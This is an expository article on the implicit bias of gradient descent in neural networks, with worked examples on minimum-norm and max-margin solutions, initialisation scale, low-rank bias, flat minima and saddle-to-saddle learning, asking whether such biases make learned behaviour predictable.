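# Implicit bias of gradient descent: how few kinds of solution training reaches, and whether they make learned behaviour predictable

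## What does it mean to say that training prefers some solutions?

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though the training objective doesn't include that preference. It matters most for neural networks, which are large enough to fit their data in an enormous number of ways. These solutions may produce different outputs on new inputs, so a trained network's behaviour on those inputs depends on which solution training reached. Much of the research set out to explain why large networks work on new data at all. A further question is whether anyone can use implicit bias to predict what a trained network will do.

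A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, most of which are also known as weights. With the parameters set, the network turns each input, such as an image, into an output, such as the word "cat". Training uses a collection of example inputs paired with the right outputs. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. In the common "stochastic" version, each step uses only a few randomly chosen examples. The parameters usually start as small random numbers. A *random seed* is the number that fixes those starting values and, usually, the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds are two attempts at the same problem.

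A network is *overparameterised* when it has enough parameters that many different settings of them fit the data equally well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, that is a little over 102,000 weights at the picture size they used. One network they trained had 1.65 million. When they gave it random labels, it fitted them all but scored at chance, about 10%, on test pictures. With the true labels, and without the usual safeguards against memorising, it also fitted the training set perfectly and got about 86% of the test pictures right. The network was the same size both times, so size alone cannot explain the good result.

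### What counts as the same solution

"Solution" can refer to a parameter setting (the list of numbers), to the function that the setting computes (which output goes with which input), or to the method by which the network gets from input to output. Two networks can easily compute the same function with different parameter settings or by different methods.

Different parameter settings can produce the same function. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two neurons, each of which multiplies x by a weight b and passes the result on if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The output is a₁·max(b₁x, 0) + a₂·max(b₂x, 0). With (a₁, b₁) = (1, 1) and (a₂, b₂) = (−1, −1), the output equals x for every x. Swapping the two neurons changes the parameter setting, but the output is still x. The same function can also be computed by different methods. One pupil might sum the numbers from 1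 to n by adding them in turn, while another multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both get the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which method each pupil used.

Learned behaviour is hard to predict when two networks give the same outputs on all inputs like the training data but use different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to sort lists of 16 numbers. Each transformer had two attention layers, which compare items in the list. The researchers kept the data order fixed and varied only the starting weights. Some runs ended up relying on one attention layer and some on both. All of them sorted 16 numbers perfectly, but only the runs that used both layers could also sort much longer lists.

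### One data point and two weights

A much smaller example shows where such differences can come from. The model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It is trained on one point, x = (1, 2), with target 5. The error is e = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, and the loss is ½e².

If w₁ grows slightly, the loss changes at the rate e·1; if w₂ grows slightly, at the rate e·2. The gradient is therefore e·(1, 2), which is e times the data point itself. One step of gradient descent with step size η is

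w ← w − η·e·x.

The error shrinks as training goes on, but the direction never changes: every update is a multiple of x. Wherever training starts, it can only slide along the line through that start in the direction (1, 2), and it stops where this line meets a perfect fit. From a start w₀ it ends at w₀ + c·x, where c has to make the prediction equal 5. Since x·x = 1 + 4 = 5, this gives c = 1 − (w₀·x)/5. A start at (0, 0) has c = 1 and ends at (1, 2). A start at (3, 0) already predicts 3, so c = 0.4 and it ends at (3.4, 0.8). With η = 0.1 the error halves at every step:

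| Step | Weights from (0, 0) | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (2, −1) | Weights from (3, 0) | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | (3.2, 0.4) | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | 0 | (3.3, 0.6) | 4.5 | 6 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 6 |

Both runs fit the data perfectly, but on the new input (2, −1), one predicts 0 and the other 6. The columns for that input stay constant because (2, −1) is at right angles to the data point x (1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0), so adding a multiple of x to the weights cannot change the prediction there. The final prediction is therefore the one the starting weights gave. On an input such as (2, 4), a multiple of the training point, every perfect fit must predict 10. Most inputs lie between these two cases. On (1, 1), for example, the two runs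 predict 3 and 4.2.

The perfect fits form a line, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which includes (5, 0) and (−95, 50). From a given start, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest to that start, even though the loss has no term for distance from it. As *Direction Matters* (2020) restates, gradient descent also finds the nearest perfect fit in linear models with any number of weights and data points, because the updates move the weights only in directions that the data span.

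### Names for the preference

"Prefers" is a figure of speech. It means that, among parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, gradient descent ends at only some, or ends at some far more often than others.

The *inductive bias* of a learning system is whatever makes it favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe it as a tie-breaker for when several models fit perfectly but disagree about unseen cases, and the algorithm has to return one of them. An inductive bias can also exclude solutions. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image, so it cannot represent most functions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends soft preferences rather than exclusion. His running example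 is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty on each coefficient that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also pass through them, but the algorithm returns the straight line because it has the lowest penalty.

In Wilson's polynomial, the preference is written into the loss. *Implicit bias* is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the training procedure rather than the loss, as with the two weights. The difference affects where training ends up. Adding the penalty 0.005·(w₁² + w₂²) to the two-weight loss, for example, creates a single best setting, close to (1, 2), and both runs drift towards it. The starting point still affects the run from (3, 0) for a long time, though. With η = 0.1, its prediction on (2, −1) falls by a thousandth of its value per step and takes about 690 steps to halve.

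Many authors call implicit bias "implicit regularisation". Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, use the two terms interchangeably and look for the penalty that, added to the loss, would reproduce what training does without it. They also note that rigorous analysis mostly covers simple settings such as shallow or linear networks, which is a reason for caution about the two-weight model. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer to reserve "regularisation" for procedures that sacrifice some fit, which training does not do here.

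*Simplicity bias* is the tendency to learn simple functions or features when more complex ones fit equally well. The term means little without a measure of simplicity. One possible measure is the sum of the squared weights, and gradient descent started at zero finds the two weights that fit with the smallest sum. But which solution is simplest by this measure depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the first input is a length, recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. The data point becomes (10, 2), and training from zero again finds the smallest weights that fit. The prediction for the same object as before, now (20, −1), is about 9.5 instead of 0. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the general point that the simplicity of a single model depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that ties any such measure to good performance on new data.

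Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar result in 2016. On images of handwritten digits, the smallest weights that fit the training set had a norm (overall size) of about 220. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 but halved the test error.

### Types, attractors and basins

A *solution type* is a class of trained networks that solve a task by the same method and generalise in the same way to unfamiliar inputs. The sorting transformers that rely on one attention layer may be one such type. An *attractor* is a solution type that many training runs reach from different starting parameters.

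*Basin* is a word about parameters and loss, and it is easy to read too much into it. A basin is a region of parameter space whose points can be joined without crossing a region of high loss. The usual test takes two trained networks A and B with about equal loss L, mixes their parameters in every proportion λ between 0 and 1, and computes the barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) gives as

max over λ of L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B)).

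If this barrier is near zero, the loss stays low along the straight line between A and B. In the two-weight example, it is exactly zero for any two perfect fits. Halfway between (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8) is (2.2, 1.4), which also fits perfectly and predicts 3 on (2, −1). The two runs therefore share a basin, even though they make different predictions on that input. In the two-neuron network, the two swapped settings compute the same function but have a barrier between them, because halfway between them every weight is zero and so is the output. For this reason, researchers often reorder the neurons of one network to match the other before measuring the barrier.

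Whether two solutions count as being in the same basin also depends on which paths between them are allowed. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes two solutions with a high barrier on the straight line between them and a flat curved path around it, and counts them as being in one basin. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) allows only straight lines, on the grounds that a curved low-loss path can connect any pair of solutions, which would make the notion of a basin trivial.

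### Three claims, and why the last can fail alone

Anyone who hopes to get from implicit bias to forecasts of behaviour needs three claims to be true:

- **Training prefers some solutions.** Of all the settings that fit the data, gradient descent reaches only some, or reaches some much more often than others.
- **The preferred solutions fall into few types.** Runs with different seeds end in a handful of solution types instead of a new one each time.
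- **The types predict behaviour.** Someone who knows the types, and knows which one a run ends in, can say what the network will do on *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs that differ systematically from the training data.

The three claims matter in practice because the same training pipeline can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data resembling the training data but behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented this problem in fields from medical imaging to language processing. If all three claims held, the pipeline would return only a few kinds of predictor.

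Training can have a strict preference without producing only a few kinds of solution, and even runs that end close together can behave differently on some inputs. When the two-weight model starts from large random weights, training still always reaches the nearest perfect fit, but the endpoints spread continuously along the line instead of forming distinct types. When the starting weights are tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.01 each, every run ends next to (1, 2), which looks like a single attractor. The predictions on the input (2, −1) then differ by only about 0.02 from run to run, but on (2000, −1000) they differ by about 22, so knowing that all the runs ended close together doesn't help predict the output there.

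Nobody can check how a network behaves on every unfamiliar input, so researchers sort training runs into types by some convenient test, such as removing an attention layer to see whether the network breaks. The claim about prediction is that networks grouped together by the test also behave alike on inputs that played no part in the sorting. This would be true by definition if networks of one type were simply those that generalise alike, but when a test defines the types it is an empirical claim, and I see no reason why it should be true in general.

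Experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues suggest how this can go wrong. When they turned from sorting to finding the smallest number in a list, the layer-removal test again separated runs that used one attention layer from runs that used both, but now the runs with one layer did better on longer lists. So one cannot predict how a network will do on longer lists just from knowing that it uses both layers. One also has to know which inputs each method gets wrong, and whether those inputs become more common as lists grow. In sorting, the decisive inputs are lists with numbers close together, which are rare at length 16 and frequent in long lists. Networks within the same group also differed. After the second attention layer was removed, most of the sorting networks that had used both still handled directly consecutive numbers, but a minority did not. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that "simplicity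 alone does not predict out-of-distribution behavior".

The terms in which theorists can describe a preference also don't translate easily into the behaviour people want to know about. Quintin, who reviewed sixteen papers on inductive bias for readers concerned with AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), points out that it is easy to rank functions by frequency, which is roughly how fast the output wiggles as the input changes. It is much harder to rank them by "how much learning them inclines the network towards liking geese".

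## Which solution does gradient descent provably reach?

Most of what theorists have proved about gradient descent concerns distances, margins and ranks. The two-weight example gave the simplest such result, that training in linear regression ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point. This result requires a perfect fit where training can stop. Classification usually has no such stopping point, because the common losses keep falling as the weights grow.

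### Linear classifiers and the widest margin

Suppose the training point x = (1, 2) has the label "yes" instead of the target 5, and the model outputs "yes" whenever its score w·x is positive. With the exponential loss, e^(−w·x), a higher score always gives a lower loss, but no finite weights bring the loss to zero. The weights therefore keep growing as long as training continues. Only their direction affects the outputs, since doubling both weights doesn't change the sign of any score.

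Every update is still a multiple of x. To keep the algebra short, take *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The score m then grows at the rate 5e^(−m), because x·x = 5, and solving this gives

m(t) = log(e^(m₀) + 5t),

where m₀ is the score at the start. The score grows like log t because each gain weakens the push that produced it. The starting weights stay in the sum, but the growing multiple of x eventually swamps them, so the direction tends to that of (1, 2) from every start.

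With a second "yes" point at (4, 1), the weights (0.2, 0.4)·log t give the old point a score of log t and the new one a score of 1.2·log t. Each point pulls on the weights with strength e^(−score), which is 1/t for the old point and 1/t^1.2 for the new one. The new point's pull fades so fast that its total effect over all time is finite. In the long run, only the points with the lowest scores, the *support vectors*, determine the direction of the weights. That direction has the widest *margin*, meaning that the line between "yes" and "no" is as far as possible from the nearest training point.

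Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this in general. They assume that some weights classify every example correctly (the data are *linearly separable*), that the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and that the step size is small enough. Then, from any start,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 (after a sign flip for the "no" examples). The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t, so the direction of w(t) tends to that of ŵ.

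Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and showed that it fails for heavier tails. The two-point example suggests why. If each point's pull fell only as a power of its score, the point (4, 1) would keep a constant fraction of the other point's influence and would always affect the direction of the solution.

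*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the maximum margin with the minimum norm in regression, since each singles out one solution among infinitely many. The margin result is stronger in that the limit doesn't depend on where training starts, so every random seed leads to the same classifier. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) adds that wide margins come with standard guarantees about accuracy on new data of the same kind.

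However, training approaches this limit extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. For example, with the single training point (1, 2), the maximum-margin classifier labels the new input (2, −1.1) "no". A run from (0, 0) gives the same label from its first step. A run from (3, 0) starts with a score of +6 on this input, which means "yes", and switches to "no" only after more than 10^65 units of training time (steps multiplied by step size). For inputs nearly at right angles to the limiting direction, the starting weights can determine the label throughout any practical training run.

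### Networks that scale

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the margin result beyond linear models to homogeneous networks. A network is *homogeneous* of order L if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. The two-neuron network from the previous section, whose neurons use the *ReLU* function max(z, 0), has order 2 because doubling every weight quadruples its output. Deep ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside a layer) are also homogeneous, and their order is the number of layers.

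Larger parameters inflate every score, so the *normalised margin* adjusts for their size. It is the lowest score on any training example divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the parameter vector θ. Lyu and Li assume an exponential-type loss, a mild regularity condition, and a moment in training at which the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls. For the exponential loss summed over the examples, this version is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^L.

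Their proof splits each movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Lengthening alone scales all scores in proportion to ‖θ‖^L, so it does not change the normalised margin. Gradient flow follows the direction of steepest descent, so it turns θ only when turning also lowers the loss. The proof uses this to derive an inequality showing that every turn strictly raises the smoothed margin. For ordinary gradient descent, the proof applies only to smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

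A margin that never falls need not reach its highest possible value. Maximising it amounts to finding the shortest θ whose score qₙ(θ) is at least 1 on every example n. Lyu and Li prove that any direction in which training settles satisfies the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* of this problem, after rescaling:

θ = Σₙ λₙ∇qₙ(θ), with λₙ ≥ 0, and λₙ = 0 wherever qₙ(θ) > 1.

At a KKT point, the parameters θ are a weighted sum of the directions that raise the scores of the support vectors, and no small change shortens θ to first order without pushing one of those scores below 1. The KKT conditions are the constrained version of "the gradient is zero", and like a zero gradient, they can hold at a point that isn't optimal. A KKT point always has the best margin for a linear classifier, but it may not for a network.

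A small example shows how training can get stuck at a worse solution. Take two ReLU neurons with positive output weights and two positive examples, (3, 2) and (−3, 2). One neuron pointing along (0, 1) can give both examples a positive score, or each neuron can point at one example and output zero on the other, because (3, 2)·(−3, 2) = −5. To score 1 on both examples, the shared neuron needs squared weights that sum to 1, while the split arrangement needs about 1.11. The split arrangement is therefore worse, with a normalised margin of 0.90 instead of 1. But an example only moves the neurons that are active on it. If the two neurons start close to the directions (3, 2) and (−3, 2), every update pushes each one further along its own example and further from becoming active on the other. They stay in the split arrangement, which is a KKT point that all nearby starts also reach.

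So the theorem allows several endpoints, depending on where training starts, and does not determine how many there are. Lyu and Li call convergence to KKT points "perhaps the best we can hope for in our setting".

Their result covers any direction that training keeps coming back to, but the direction might circle forever, and they built a smooth homogeneous function on which it does. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled this out for homogeneous networks made of the usual layers. These networks are "definable" functions, which cannot oscillate endlessly. The direction of θ therefore traces a path of finite length, so it converges, and so does the normalised score of every training example.

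Even so, training can be far from the limit in practice. When Lyu and Li trained a network on handwritten digits in 2019, its normalised margin was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data and was still rising slowly. Raising the step size as the loss fell increased the margin to about 1.2 × 10⁻³, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Strict homogeneity excludes networks with *skip connections*, which add a layer's input to its output and which nearly all modern networks contain. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to many of these networks. Suppose multiplying the parameters by c multiplies one part of the output by c and another part by c². If the parameters grow a hundredfold, the first part grows a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold, so the second part eventually dominates the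 output. Cai and colleagues call a network *nearly homogeneous* if its departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than the leading part. They also require training to reach a loss that is small compared with this departure. Then the normalised margin rises almost steadily, the direction of the parameters converges, and the limit is a KKT point under an extra condition on the gradients. The margin here is that of the leading part alone. The result covers common image networks such as ResNet-152, provided they have no batch normalisation.

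### When the scale of the start matters

In regression, the final solution depends on the starting weights, and their size can matter even when it doesn't affect the starting function. The standard example is the *diagonal linear network*, a linear model in which each weight is written as w = u² − v² and gradient descent trains u and v. If every u and v starts at the same number α, then every w starts at 0, whatever α is.

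Train this model on the point (1, 2) with target 5, as before. The gradient for u is proportional to u itself, so each u grows exponentially while its partner v shrinks, and the weight on input i becomes

wᵢ = α²(e^(k·xᵢ) − e^(−k·xᵢ)),

where k is a single number that rises until the prediction reaches 5. If α is large, a small k suffices. The bracket is then close to 2k·xᵢ, and the weights are proportional to (1, 2), as in ordinary gradient descent from zero. If α is small, k has to become large, and the second weight, whose exponent is twice as big, runs away from the first:

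| Starting size α | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 2) | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 5 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 5 | −2.11 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 5 | −2.46 |

The top row has nearly the smallest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of any perfect fit. The bottom row is close to (0, 2.5), the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), which ignores the first input. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth et al., 2020) proves that, for any training data, this model's solution moves from the smallest L2 norm to the smallest L1 norm as α shrinks, provided that gradient flow reaches a perfect fit.

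Theorists call the two extremes the *lazy* and the *rich* regime. With α = 10, the second u only has to move from 10 to about 10.05. Over such short distances a network behaves like a linear model in its parameters, which gives the L2 result. With α = 0.01, the parameters grow to many times their starting size, and large ones grow faster than small ones. This favours sparse solutions, which use few inputs. All four runs in the table have the same initial function, loss, architecture and data, so predicting the output on (2, −1) also requires knowing α.

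### Low rank without a small norm

A larger test case is *matrix factorisation*. The task is to fill in a table of numbers from a few known entries, such as predicting how people would rate films they haven't seen. The model represents the table as a product of two square matrices, W = W₂W₁, and both are trained on the known entries. The product can equal any table, so the missing entries could take any values. Training from small initial weights nevertheless tends to find tables of low *rank*, whose rows are all combinations of the same few patterns.

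The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its non-zero *singular values*, and its *nuclear norm* is their sum. The nuclear norm is the L1 norm of the singular values, so the result for diagonal networks suggests that training might minimise it. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that training does this when it starts close to zero, but proved it only for the case in which the matrices that describe the observations commute.

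Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe a 2×2 matrix completion problem in which moving closer to low rank means increasing the norm. The known entries are 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right, and the top left is missing. Putting 0 there gives the smallest possible nuclear norm, which is 2. Every exact solution has a determinant (top left times bottom right, minus the product of the other two entries) of −1. But under the paper's conditions on initialization, gradient flow cannot change the determinant's sign. If the determinant starts positive, top left times bottom right must always exceed the product of the other two entries. As training fits the known entries, that product tends to 1 and the bottom right tends to 0, so the top left must grow without limit.

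Late in such a run, the table might have 100 at the top left, 1 at the top right and bottom left, and 0.02 at the bottom right. Its singular values are about 100.01 and 0.01, so it is nearly rank one, but its nuclear norm is fifty times larger than necessary. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the table goes to infinity, so replacing the nuclear norm with another norm would not make the conjecture true in this case. Razin and Cohen proposed that training lowers the rank instead. Li and colleagues later formally refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture and gave evidence that training from vanishingly small weights matches a heuristic that raises the rank one step at a time. This makes the order of learning part of the explanation, and the next section covers it.

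Rank can also change inside a network while its function stays the same. In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (2023), Varre, Vladarean and colleagues studied regression with two fully connected linear layers, starting the hidden layer at a scale γ and the output layer at zero. The network as a whole reaches the fit with the smallest L2 norm for every γ, so unlike in the diagonal network, the scale has no effect on the predictions, but it does affect the hidden layer. If the network has one output and its final weight vector has length 1, their formula gives the hidden layer one singular value of about 1.00 and sets all the others to 0.045 when γ = 0.001. When γ = 10, all of them are close to 4.5. The hidden layer is therefore dominated by the one feature the task needs at the smaller γ, but not at the larger one.

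### ReLU regression and an impossibility result

All these regression models are linear in their inputs. For ReLU networks, *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves a comparable result under strong conditions. The network has one hidden layer, all training inputs are at right angles to one another, and the starting weights are vanishingly small, with each neuron's input and output weights equal in size. At least one neuron with a positive output weight must also start out active on every example with a positive target, and at least one with a negative output weight on every example with a negative target. Gradient flow then reaches a perfect fit whose parameters have the smallest possible L2 norm. Boursier and colleagues regard the requirement of right angles as the main limitation. In their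 experiments on other data, neurons kept changing direction while they grew, which the proof has to exclude.

Vardi and Shamir (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, showed that no such rule holds for all data, even for one neuron, max(w·x, 0). Suppose that whenever gradient flow from zero reaches a perfect fit, that fit has the lowest value of some function R of the weights among all perfect fits. They proved that R must then have the same value for all non-zero weights. Such an R always meets the condition, but it doesn't favour any fit over another.

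The way a ReLU switches off helps explain why such a rule is hard to find. An input with target 0 changes the weights only while the neuron is active on it. Once the neuron outputs zero on that input, the changes stop, but the earlier ones are not undone. The final weights therefore depend on which inputs the neuron was active on during training, and a score computed from the final weights alone does not reflect that history.

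The impossibility result rules out a single formula, computed from the parameters, that gives the exact endpoint for every dataset. It does not rule out approximate rules or rules that hold on some datasets. Vardi and Shamir showed that the neuron's final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data perfectly. Boursier and colleagues suspect that their minimum-norm rule holds well beyond inputs at right angles to each other, except in degenerate cases.

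### Large steps, noise and flat minima

Gradient flow has no step size and no randomness, and both affect where real training can stop. Let h be the curvature of the loss in some direction near a minimum. One step of size η multiplies a small displacement from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, the displacement grows with each step, and training cannot settle at that minimum. Large steps therefore limit training to flat minima, since the loss rises too steeply around sharp ones. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that the curvature in several kinds of network rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value.

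A flatter solution need not behave differently from a sharper one. Suppose a model with parameters a and b outputs their product, and the target is 1. The solutions (1, 1) and (3, 1/3) both fit perfectly, but their curvatures, a² + b², are 2 and about 9.1. With a step size of 0.5, training can settle only where the curvature is at most 4, so it can settle at the first solution but not the second, although both compute the same product. Any link between flatness and simplicity therefore has to be proved for each kind of network.

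*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves which solution two-layer networks reach when trained with small steps and random noise added to the labels. This noise persists even where the network fits every example, and it keeps pushing the parameters along the set of perfect fits towards flatter ones. For high-dimensional data and certain activation functions, training always ends with every neuron carrying a copy of the same linear feature. The solution is simple in the sense that its feature matrix has rank one. The result depends on label noise, which ordinary training doesn't add.

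Ordinary stochastic gradient descent gets its noise from the random choice of examples. In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) asked which minima can withstand that noise. The answer depends on *coherence*, which measures how far the losses on different examples curve in the same directions. In their test case, each input is +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two inputs. A two-layer ReLU network can solve this using only those two inputs or using C inputs, most of them irrelevant, with one neuron for each of the 2^C patterns. Chang and Khanna constructed these solutions to be equally flat, as measured by the sum of all curvatures. Their upper bound on the quantity that governs coherence halves with each additional input, so they conclude that solutions using fewer inputs are more stable.

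This supports simplicity in the sense of using few inputs, but only locally. The analysis approximates the loss by a quadratic around a given minimum, so it addresses only whether training stays at a minimum it has already reached. The matching experiment also started close to the constructed solutions. In full training runs, Chang and Khanna compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a variant designed to find flat regions, which by their theory should favour coherent solutions even more. The measured coherence instead fell from about 134 to 66 at the strongest setting, although the learned features became slightly simpler.

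### What the theorems leave out about transformers

The margin theorems don't yet cover the transformers behind language models. Attention in these networks normally uses the *softmax* function, which turns scores into proportions that add up to 1, and normalisation layers rescale their inputs to a standard size. The outputs of both stay bounded however large the parameters become, so these components behave as if their order were 0. Cai and colleagues' definition of near-homogeneity requires an order of at least 1. Linear and ReLU attention, which don't use softmax, do fit the definition. Cai and colleagues believe they can widen it to include softmax and normalisation layers, but leave this to future work.

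The usual way of training language models breaks other assumptions. Soudry and colleagues note that their result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive methods such as Adam, the usual choice for transformers, change the bias. The margin theorems also assume that the model gets every training example right. A language model predicts the next word, and the same short opening can continue differently in different documents, so no parameter setting can rank the correct word first every time.

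## Why do networks learn simple patterns before complex ones?

Training from very small weights seems to raise the rank of the learned solution one step at a time. A two-layer network without ReLUs is enough to show why. It can represent only what a single layer can, but its second layer changes how fast different parts of the solution appear. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out when each part appears.

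### Two patterns, two speeds

The network predicts W₂W₁x. Suppose it has two uncorrelated inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and two targets, 4x₁ and x₂. Any linear task with inputs like these splits into separate patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with some strength s. The strengths, here 4 and 1, are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets.

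Give each pattern a hidden neuron to itself, with input weight a and output weight b. The network then expresses the pattern with strength u = ab, and the pattern adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, because a change in a affects the output only to the extent that b passes it on. If a and b start equal they stay equal, so u = a² and

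du/dt = 2a·da/dt = 2u(s − u).

A pattern that the network barely expresses therefore grows slowly, however large the error is. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from u₀ to u:

t = (1/2s)·ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))].

A pattern is half learned, with u = s/2, at t = (1/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1). If both patterns start at u₀ = 0.001, the strong one reaches this point at t = ln(3999)/8 ≈ 1.04 and the weak one at t = ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45.

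| Time | Strong pattern (s = 4) | Weak pattern (s = 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5 | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.749 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.957 | 0.001 |

This order comes from multiplying two small weights together. A single layer would not produce it, because its weight for each pattern would follow dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, every pattern would reach half strength at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, regardless of s.

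### Plateaus and drops

The loss in the table hardly moves at first, drops sharply around t = 1, hardly moves between 1.5 and 2, and then drops again. Each flat stretch, or plateau, occurs near a *saddle point*, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. One saddle is where all the weights are zero, and another is where the network has fully learned the strong pattern but the weak pattern's two weights are zero. Neither of those two weights can move while the other is exactly zero, but the loss falls if both grow together. Training slows down as it passes close to this second saddle around t = 2.

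Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus, but the drops stay just as steep. With u₀ = 0.000001, the halfway times become 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap between them doubles. The climb from 10% to 90% of full strength still takes 0.55 for the strong pattern and 2.20 for the weak one, because u₀ cancels out of that calculation.

Researchers call this progression *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. In the example, the network has rank 0 at the first saddle, rank 1 at the second and rank 2 at the end. Training cannot get stuck on the way, because every stopping point of such a network is either the best solution or a saddle.

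The formula is exact only when the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights already keep the patterns apart. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation in simulations that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched a network with tanh neurons (which squash their input into the range −1 to 1), but they warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent".

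### Which networks move from saddle to saddle?

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a broader account that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. It treats a layer as a sum of *units*, where a unit is a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small pattern detector) or an attention head (one of several comparisons an attention layer makes in parallel).

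They prove that if a narrow network has a point with zero gradient, every wider network of the same kind has one that computes the same function. The wider network can, for example, set its extra unit to zero, or copy an existing unit and split the output weight between the two. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical updates and so stay identical, which lets a network with many units keep behaving like one with few. Together these results give a chain of saddles, joined by paths along which the network acts as if it had one more unit than before. "Simple" here means needing few units, which corresponds to low rank in linear networks, few kinks (places where the slope changes) in ReLU networks, and few kernels or heads in the others.

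Showing that training follows these paths is harder. Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyse this, partly by heuristic argument, for two-layer networks in which each unit's response is linear or quadratic in its inner weights. In the linear case, as in the example with strengths 4 and 1, all units turn towards the strongest pattern, so the data determine the order in which the network learns the patterns.

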